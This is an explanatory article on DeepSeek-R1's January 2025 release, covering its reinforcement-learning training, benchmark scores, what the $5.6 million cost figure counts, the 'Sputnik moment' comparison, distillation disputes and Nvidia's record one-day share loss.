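# DeepSeek-R1 and the "Sputnik moment" claim of January 2025

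## The release of R1 and the comparison with Sputnik

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January 2025. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owned and funded the company, which was then eighteen months old. R1 works through mathematical, scientific and programming problems at length before it answers, and on several tests it matched o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI was then selling. Anyone could download R1 for free. Seven days after the release, American technology shares fell steeply, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's phrase "AI's Sputnik moment" was repeated on the floor of the US Senate.

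People concluded from the release that the United States had lost its lead in AI, that powerful AI had become cheap to make, that the world would need fewer chips, and that American restrictions on selling chips to China had failed. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. The comparison with Sputnik mostly concerns the American lead.

### How DeepSeek built R1

Developers build a model like R1 in stages. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, they adjust a network's numerical parameters until it predicts text well across a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been trained for particular uses. R1's base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the whole final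 training run at $5.576 million. DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 chips for the run. US export controls kept Nvidia's H100 out of China, so Nvidia designed the H800, a reduced version, to sell there within the rules of the time.

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. DeepSeek got this behaviour from V3-Base by reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first version, R1-Zero, that learned this way without any human-written examples of reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Fixed rules gave credit for a correct result (a number that matched the key, or code that passed its tests) and for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training then favoured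 or discouraged each answer according to how its reward $r_i$ compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one a push of about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

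During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and further rounds of training meant to make the model useful for writing and general questions.

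DeepSeek then published R1's weights, which are its trained parameters, under the MIT licence, so that anyone could run the model, change it or use it commercially. Models released this way are called "open-weight". Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the term does not imply that the training data or the full development process is public. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data.

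### How good and how cheap it was

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 with the words "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". The scores in the technical paper mostly support this claim for mathematics and competitive programming, but support it less well in other areas.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
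| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The AIME difference is too small to be meaningful. The 2024 contest had 30 problems, so 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one problem. The two columns also come from different sources, because Guo and colleagues had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and copied its scores from OpenAI's reports. They also report that R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, sometimes reasoned far too long about easy questions, and had not improved much on V3 at software engineering, where each test runs too slowly for large-scale reinforcement learning.

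R1 stood out for its price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while VentureBeat gave o1's price as $60, about 27 times as much. R1 also cost less than models that did no extended reasoning. Taboga lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at $10 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $15.

A low price does not necessarily mean a low cost, since a company can sell at a loss. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla alleged on 24 January that DeepSeek was faking its costs as an act of Chinese economic warfare. Because R1's weights were public, any firm could check the cost of running it by renting chips, serving the model and measuring its own spending. The cost of training R1 is much harder to check from outside.

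### From release to alarm

DeepSeek published V3 and its cost figure on 26 December 2024, but few people outside the field noticed. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a plan by SoftBank, OpenAI and other companies to spend $500 billion on AI data centres in the United States. Share prices barely reacted to R1 for most of that week. Taboga dates the main market movement to 24–27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had begun to circulate.

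Reports differ on the date and exact text of Andreessen's "Sputnik moment" post. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reproduces the post, which is dated Sunday 26 January and reads "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot had passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day.

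The same day, Trump spoke to House Republicans in Florida. According to the official transcript in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, he told them that R1's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries" and that they needed to concentrate on winning. DW's wire-based report, *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025), begins the sentence with "Hopefully", which is not in the transcript. Trump had just described the cheaper Chinese method as good news ("I view that as a positive, as an asset"), on the grounds that American companies would adopt it and get the same result for less money. He also added a caution that many commentators left out that day, which was that nobody really knew whether the reports were true.

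### What happened in 1957, and how R1 compares

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (Malik, 2025) quotes a confidential White House report, which warned that American prestige had "sustained a severe blow". The launch also raised military fears, because a rocket that can lift a satellite can also carry a warhead to another continent. Over the next eleven months, the US government responded with new institutions and money. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up ARPA, an agency for advanced military research. In July President Eisenhower signed the act that created NASA, and in September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

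R1 was probably less of a surprise to specialists than the Sputnik comparison implies, because they had two months' warning. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article in the newsletter of the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, rated it comparable to OpenAI's o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests and reported that DeepSeek had promised an open release. V3 came out a month later. The author who analysed R1 for the research group Epoch AI had already described V3's architecture, which R1 shares.

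The White House seems to have been less prepared. Meyer (2025) judged in Fortune that R1 had blindsided the administration as well as investors. Urbanomic's afterword *Apology for Western Theory of AI* describes R1 as having astonished many Western AI-watchers, and suggests that people in China may have wondered why. But specialists had also had some warning of Sputnik, because the Soviet Union announced in 1955 that it meant to launch a satellite. In both cases the shock was greatest among people who had not been following the work, so in this respect the analogy holds up rather better than its critics allow.

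The comparison with Sputnik is weaker on the question of who was ahead. In October 1957 the United States had no satellite, and it launched its first almost four months later. In January 2025 OpenAI already had o1 on sale. The month before, it had also announced a successor, o3, which scored 96.7% on AIME 2024 and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, although the public could not yet use it. Taboga accordingly places R1 near the frontier. Hetzner wrote on the morning of the market fall that China might be about to eclipse the United States, but a tie with a model already on sale is weak evidence for that. The scores do show that DeepSeek caught up quickly, since four months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the Chinese company was giving away a model that was as good or better. No American company had yet published the weights of a model that reasoned as well.

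Congress founded no new agency in response to R1 and passed nothing like the education act of 1958. The largest American announcement of the month, the privately funded Stargate project, came six days before Nvidia's shares collapsed, and Trump's order revoking his predecessor's AI rules also dated from the week before. In his speech on 27 January, Trump called on companies to compete, and companies were the first to react. According to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward, and Meta reportedly set four teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built its model. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, still insisting that the country was "on the right track". Congress later included a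 provision on DeepSeek by name in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, ordering the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to remove the company's software from their devices.

### Who used the comparison, and for what

Andreessen's six-word post contained no argument. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, supplied one on 31 January, when its partner Alex Rampell republished an essay from The Free Press. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) concedes that the analogy is "a bit imprecise" but claims that it understates the matter. Rockets are scarce and slow to build, he argues, whereas software can be copied instantly, and AI may become part of every kind of work and produce much of what people read. He adds that whoever controls it can shape what people believe about Tiananmen Square or Covid. In his account, the Biden administration tried to hold back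 American open models for fear that China would copy them, and now a Chinese company had released an open model that Americans were copying. He concludes that the United States should embrace open models and regulate lightly.

The part about Biden is wrong in an important respect, because his executive order of 2023 did not bar open models. It required developers to report on training runs above a certain size and asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's report of July 2024 recommended against restricting them. The firm also stood to gain from Rampell's recommendation. It invests in start-ups that build products on other companies' models, and a free and capable model lowers their costs. It had also invested in Mistral AI, a French developer of open-weight models, which the essay names as a possible supplier. The case for open models can still be right, and R1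 is fair evidence that a country cannot keep such models scarce by withholding its own. But Sputnik is an odd comparison for Rampell to use, because he describes the response to it as an expensive federal crash programme and was asking Washington to do less.

Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Democrats in the Senate, also used the phrase "Sputnik moment", to call for more government action. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement in the Congressional Record for 27 January, Schumer (2025) spoke of "today's announcement from China", although R1 had been out for a week and the new event that day was the fall in share prices. In a longer speech the next day, which the Senate Democrats published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said that the app had reached first place "within hours" of the announcement, but it had taken about a week. His main claim,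 that China "is catching up with the U.S. on AI", was more cautious than the Sputnik comparison. He wanted bipartisan legislation and public investment, as he had in the previous Congress.

Within five days, one man had used the comparison to call for deregulation and the other to call for legislation. Each had held his position before R1 appeared, and the events of 1957 seem to lend little support to either.

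### Objections to the comparison

Kenan Malik, a columnist for the Observer, rejects the "Sputnik moment" label outright. He thinks R1 changed the economics but was technically no advance on existing language models and was just as prone to invent facts. He cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims 30% of the time and gave no answer 53% of the time, compared with 40% and 22% for ten leading chatbots. Malik argues that people would have praised the same model without panic if it had come from an American university.

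That last point is persuasive, at least about the politicians, but the technical one goes too far. R1 was no more capable than o1, but it was far ahead of the models most people were using. One table gives AIME 2024 scores of 79.8% for R1, 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The NewsGuard audit concerned the news, which DeepSeek had not trained R1 to reason about.

Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, proposed "Google moment" as a better name. He meant the Google of about 2004, which had learned to run an enormous service on cheap, ordinary computers by writing better software. Wong objected to the Sputnik comparison because the Soviet Union shared little about how it had launched its satellite, while DeepSeek published its weights and a long account of its methods, so American engineers could start copying them the same week. This seems the most useful of the objections,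 because it changes what one should expect next. A secret method gives its owner a lead until others learn it, but everybody can soon use a published one, so any advantage has to come from chips, staff, customers or something else.

An objection from China came in July 2026, when People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* attributed the label to a Cold War mentality that treats every Chinese advance as a threat. The article proposes "DeepSeek Moment" instead, for technology that is cheap, open and meant to benefit all countries, and traces this spirit to thousands of years of Chinese civilisation. R1 is open, but the rest is difficult to reconcile with what Chinese state media wrote at the time. In February 2025 the Xinhua news agency told much the same story as the Sputnik comparison, celebrating R1 as an arrival out of nowhere that had put China in front and left the United States to follow.

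### How four groups talked about the same model

The Xinhua example comes from Liu and Widder (2026), who summarise their research in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. They compared how the US government, Chinese state media, Reddit users, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They sorted the material into three themes and tied each to a physical object: sovereignty to the chip, scale to the data centre, and openness to the file of weights.

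The sources differ most clearly over the H800 chip. American official texts described it as a gap in export controls and DeepSeek's success with it as a reason to tighten them. Xinhua's website presented the same chip as proof that the American blockade had failed. Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered for DeepSeek took a more sober view than either government, noting that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

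Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps to create one. Officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the resulting data centres and controls as evidence that the race is real. On this view, "who is winning?" is the wrong question because it assumes the race exists independently of the commentary about it.

The comparison is good evidence of how people talked, and it would explain why so many of them invoked Sputnik when the scores showed a tie. It cannot establish that the talk caused the spending. Stargate's timing rules out R1 as a cause of that project, but not the earlier years of talk about a race. Some of what people meant by "winning" can also be measured, such as whether R1 matched o1 on a given test. Liu and Widder's finding about scale is harder to dismiss. R1 had reached competitive performance with a small fraction of the computing power that people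 assumed its American rivals needed, which seemed to be a reason to build less. Neither government drew that conclusion, and American officials cited efficient Chinese models as a reason to build data centres and power supply faster.

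## What the $5.6 million figure counts

The $5.6 million in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is the price of the chip time for one complete training run. Much of the confusion in January 2025 came from comparing that price with larger figures, such as an American company's total spending.

### The sum

DeepSeek measured its training in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips for each trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for all 14.8 trillion. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a base model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get about $5.6 million.

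| Stage | H800 hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer context | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating example data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Added for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

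The rent is an accounting convention. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably did not pay this rent.

The main limit, which DeepSeek stated right after the total, is that the sum excludes "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it contributes.) The sum also excludes salaries and chip purchases. The table has no line for the cost of an early R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 some of its reasoning during post-training.

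The R1 rows became public only in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to its supplement, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. The table does not include DeepSeek's earlier trials of the method on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips.

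Turning V3-Base, an existing base model, into a reasoning model cost $294,000. R1 could not exist without V3-Base, so the final-run cost of R1 is about $5.87 million. Many readers took $294,000 to be the whole cost. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes this mistake, although the article itself correctly adds the "$6 million or so" for the base model.

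### What made the run cheap

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" network uses every parameter to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of them belong to small sub-networks called experts. A typical layer has one expert that every token uses and 256 others. The layer scores how well each of the 256 suits the token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. As a result, each token uses only 37 billion parameters, or 5.5% of the total.

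*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, puts the computation needed to train V3 at 250 billion operations per token. A dense Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as V3, needs 394 billion, and Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion.

The design is hard to train partly because some experts receive too many tokens while others sit idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that the layer uses only to choose where to send each token. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

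The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens must be sent between them, and the links between H800s are slower than those between H100s. Epoch AI roughly estimates that sending tokens to their experts could have taken 11 days of a 55-day run, and that all the traffic together could have taken longer than the run itself. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines and had chips compute on one batch while the data for another was in transit.

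DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so one unusually large number can force all the others to round to nearly zero. To prevent this, DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks (128 at a time for the signals passing through the network) and scaled each block separately. It also moved running totals to a more precise format at short intervals, because the H800 loses accuracy when it adds many 8-bit products. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training. Few developers had published results from 8-bit training at this scale, but Patel and colleagues write that leading American labs had been using it for some time.

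Multi-head latent attention, the method that commentators praised most, probably did little to lower the $5.6 million training figure, because it saves memory when the model is running. To avoid repeating work, a language model stores two sets of numbers, "keys" and "values", for every token it has already read or written. V3 compresses both into one short vector, stores that, and expands it when needed. This takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long, that is 0.7 gigabytes instead of 5.2, so one chip can serve more users at once. The method therefore helps explain R1's low price. It also helps in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write many long answers.

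DeepSeek also saved computation in R1's reinforcement learning. The standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the reward is hard to predict when the model reasons at length, because the model may later reverse what it has just written. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the second network and compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, as in the formula given earlier. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage seems to be that it needs less computation and tuning.

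### Whether the figure is credible

Neal Khosla's allegation that DeepSeek had faked its costs is testable, because the amount of arithmetic in a training run follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI's check therefore begins with

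$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can do at most $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second. At that rate, the chips could have done about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 2.664 million hours, and DeepSeek used roughly 23% of that capacity. If it had secretly used three times as many hours, the share would have been below 8%, which would be strangely low for such a skilled engineering team. Epoch AI thought even 23% was unimpressive, and was more puzzled that the run had cost so much.

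Zhao and colleagues later reported a utilisation of 43.7%. The apparent contradiction arises because they measured against the chip's 16-bit peak. Against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, utilisation is about 22%. They also reported a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek had claimed. These are the company's own measurements, so they show only that its account is consistent.

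*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) uses general formulas for networks of this type to make a separate estimate of $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. The dollar figure is lower mostly because Press assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour. He calls the agreement on hours "remarkably good", but some of it is luck, because he made two errors with opposite effects. Epoch AI's simpler calculation is therefore better evidence. Press's total is too high because he assumed that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek extended V3 to that length only after pretraining. This error is offset to some extent because he counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, where Epoch AI counts two.

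Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights, but they cannot check the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens, the cost would have doubled and the weights would look much the same. Still, the reported 14.8 trillion is a normal amount for a model of this size, and nobody seems to have produced evidence of a different number.

Epoch AI also estimated that R1's added training cost about $1 million, eight months before DeepSeek disclosed a figure of $294,000. The estimate was about 3.4 times the disclosed figure, which is decent given how little was public, though two errors probably offset each other. Epoch AI guessed from DeepSeek's earlier work that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 answers. DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, for a smaller model trained in the same way. If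 R1-Zero's steps were the same size, the model generated far fewer answers than Epoch AI assumed, and the chips ran far less efficiently.

### One run or a whole company

Patel and colleagues accept that the training run may have cost what DeepSeek reported, but think the headline "$6M" is wrong as the cost of the model. They compare it to quoting one part from a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They also write that multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months to develop.

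If the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, the V3 run used about 0.6% of their annual computing capacity. But the billions spent on hardware aren't a good measure of V3's cost either, because DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent fund, High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. The servers also run the chatbot and will last for several more models. Patel and colleagues identify about 10,000 of the chips as H800s and 10,000 as H100s. The rest appear to be H20s, which are less suited to training, and DeepSeek still had many H20s on order.

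The estimate also rests on the firm's own research, much of which it introduces with "we believe", and at least one of its inferences now looks wrong. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had withheld the amount of computing used for R1 because it would reveal that the company had more chips than its public account suggested. DeepSeek later published the amount, which was 512 chips for less than two weeks.

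A company that already has skilled engineers, a cluster and DeepSeek's published method could expect to pay about $6 million in chip time to repeat the run. Developing the method from scratch would also mean paying for failed experiments, so the hundreds of millions are a better guide to that cost.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

Even on final-run cost alone, V3 may have been less unusual than it looked. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from his own company, Anthropic. He wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, nine to twelve months before his essay. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year as methods and hardware improve. On that trend, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a quarter to a third as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. Amodei judged V3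 to be weaker than Sonnet, which roughly halved the expected cost again. He concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier.

Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, a little short of the trend. If Sonnet cost $45 million, the reduction would match the trend.

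The other inputs are also uncertain. In 2020 Amodei's team had published a much slower rate, 1.68-fold a year, though it covered only improvements in algorithms. At that rate, the expected saving is only about 3.4-fold, and V3 cost less than expected. The factor of two is a competitor's judgement, and DeepSeek rated V3 as comparable to Sonnet. Amodei also wanted stricter export controls and was arguing that V3 gave no reason to relax them. But no plausible choice of inputs makes V3 a hundred times cheaper than expected. That impression came from comparing the $6 million for one run with the billions that American companies spend in total.

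### Comparisons in the same unit

The fairest comparisons use chip-hours for the final training of a single model, which few American developers publish. Meta publishes them for its Llama models in a model card reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a figure for the company's first open-weight reasoning models.

| Model | Released | Chip-hours | Active parameters |
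|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 30.84 million (H100) | 405 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.0 million (H100) | 70 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.79 million (H800) | 37 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 2.1 million (H100) | 5.1 billion |

An H800 computes as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its slower links between chips, so GPU-hours on the two are roughly comparable. V3 used an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) judges Llama's performance "comparable or worse". The paper warns that the two models differ in too many ways for the ratio to measure any one improvement. Most of the gap seems to come from V3's mixture-of-experts design, since both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama needed almost ten times as many operations for each. At $2 per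 GPU-hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million, so DeepSeek had a large advantage over the best American open-weight model of the time.

That advantage did not last long. Seven months after R1, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b in 2.1 million chip-hours, about a fifth fewer than V3's pretraining alone. At its highest reasoning setting and without tools, it scored 95.8% on AIME 2024 and 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, well above R1, although R1 remained better at the Aider-Polyglot code-editing test. Like DeepSeek's figure, OpenAI's omits the cost of developing the training techniques, which were similar to those behind its o3 model.

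For the models that people most often compared with R1, including o1 and GPT-4o, there are no published chip-hours to set beside DeepSeek's.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. In January 2025, media reported that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's outputs. If so, some of R1's ability would have come from work that OpenAI had paid for. The chip-hours in the table would stay the same, but they would be a worse guide to the cost of reaching R1's level independently.

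DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplement, they say that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

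The denial about reasoning is believable. OpenAI did not show users o1's full chain of thought, so it would have been hard to copy, and R1-Zero learned by having its own attempts scored, without worked examples. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. However, the two answers cover only pretraining and reasoning examples. DeepSeek also trained R1 on roughly 200,000 examples from V3's post-training, for tasks such as writing, and neither answer rules out that another company's model helped produce them.

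The accusations grew more specific in 2026, but they concern later conduct. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September, American agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Martindale points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that blocking direct attacks may be fairly simple, but a company can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. At the end of October, IBTimes UK relayed reports in *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) that DeepSeek had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's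 GPT-6 Astra.

These accusations make it more plausible that DeepSeek would use a rival's outputs when it could get them, but they are not evidence about how it trained R1, and most come from its competitors. They also don't show how much distillation helps. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much it contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

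## Why Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in a day

Nvidia designs most of the chips on which American companies train and run large AI models. On Monday 27 January 2025 its shares fell 17%, their steepest one-day fall since March 2020. No company had ever lost so much market value in a day. Bloomberg put the loss at $589 billion in *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*, while Reuters reported $593 billion.

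Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Nvidia had about 24.49 billion shares, which closed at $142.62 on the Friday. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, a republished CNBC report, gives Monday's close as $118.58, so the loss was

$$(142.62 - 118.58) \times 24.49 \text{ billion} \approx \$589 \text{ billion.}$$

Historical price data put Monday's close at $118.42, which gives $593 billion. The two totals therefore probably differ because of 16 cents a share.

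Nvidia also held the previous record, a loss of $279 billion in September 2024, when its shares fell 9%. Both records partly reflect how large the company had become. It was worth about $3.5 trillion before the January fall, so even a 1% drop would have cost shareholders $35 billion.

Companies that sell computing equipment lost the most. Broadcom, another chipmaker, also fell 17%, and Oracle, a partner in Stargate, fell 14%. According to Taboga, the main index of semiconductor shares lost 9.1%, but the Nasdaq 100, which covers large companies of many kinds, lost only 3.0%. Some of the biggest buyers of chips did much better. Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%, although Microsoft lost 2.1% and Alphabet 4.2%. This pattern fits a worry about chip sales better than a fear that China was beating American AI developers. Cheaper AI hurts the sellers of computing power and may save the buyers money.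 If investors had mainly feared Chinese competition, Meta's shares should have fallen, because its Llama models competed directly with DeepSeek's.

### From cheap training to lower profits

Investors reasoned, roughly, that DeepSeek had trained a model close to the best for about $6 million, and that if other laboratories could do the same, they would need fewer chips or could use weaker ones like DeepSeek's H800s. Nvidia would then earn less than investors had expected, so its shares were worth less. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that DeepSeek might disrupt an AI business model that "relies on high end chips and extensive computing power".

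The premise about cost is partly true, although the $6 million covers only one training run. The step from profits to the share price is also sound, because a share is a claim on future profits. The step from cheaper training to fewer chips is weak, because it assumes that laboratories want a fixed amount of AI and will stop buying chips once they have it. It also leaves out the chips that run models after training, as Nvidia pointed out in its statement that day. A reasoning model such as R1 needs more computing to answer a question than an ordinary chatbot does.

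Investors could sell without being certain of the argument. If they saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia's future profits would be half what they had thought, expected profits fell by a third of a half, or about 17%.

### Why the fall came when it did

The $5.6 million figure had been public for a month by 27 January. It may have mattered little at first because V3 was not a reasoning model. A cheap model threatens Nvidia's sales only if it can replace expensive ones, and investors had no proof that V3 could lead to a rival for o1 until R1 came out on 20 January. This explains fairly well why Nvidia's shares did not fall before R1's release, but not why they took another week to fall after it. American markets were closed for a public holiday on 20 January but open for the next four days, and that week Nvidia overtook Apple to become the world's most valuable company.

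Taboga's explanation, that investors waited for adoption figures and outside analyses, fits the timing, since DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT over the weekend. But the app's success is an odd reason to expect lower demand for chips, because downloads are unrelated to what a model cost to train, and a popular chatbot needs more chips to serve its users. The ranking may have mattered only because it brought R1 to the attention of people who do not read technical reports. The analyses spread during the same few days, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whether they or the ranking moved prices.

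Good news for Nvidia may also have hidden an earlier market reaction to R1. Trump announced Stargate on January 21, and on January 24 Meta said it would raise its capital spending by about half, to as much as $65 billion. Both plans were likely to bring large orders for chips.

Amodei thought that V3 was the real innovation and should have drawn attention in December, and he called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said people were surprised because they had missed the earlier steps in a steady decline in costs and mistook the latest one for a collapse. That would help explain the delayed reaction, but it is his impression, and he offered no data on what investors knew.

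### When efficiency raises spending

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, an effect now called the Jevons paradox. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, but people found so many new uses for the cheaper steam power that total consumption rose. Analysts at the financial firm Cantor made a similar argument about AI on the day Nvidia's shares fell. They expected progress to leave "the AI industry wanting more compute, not less" and recommended buying the shares.

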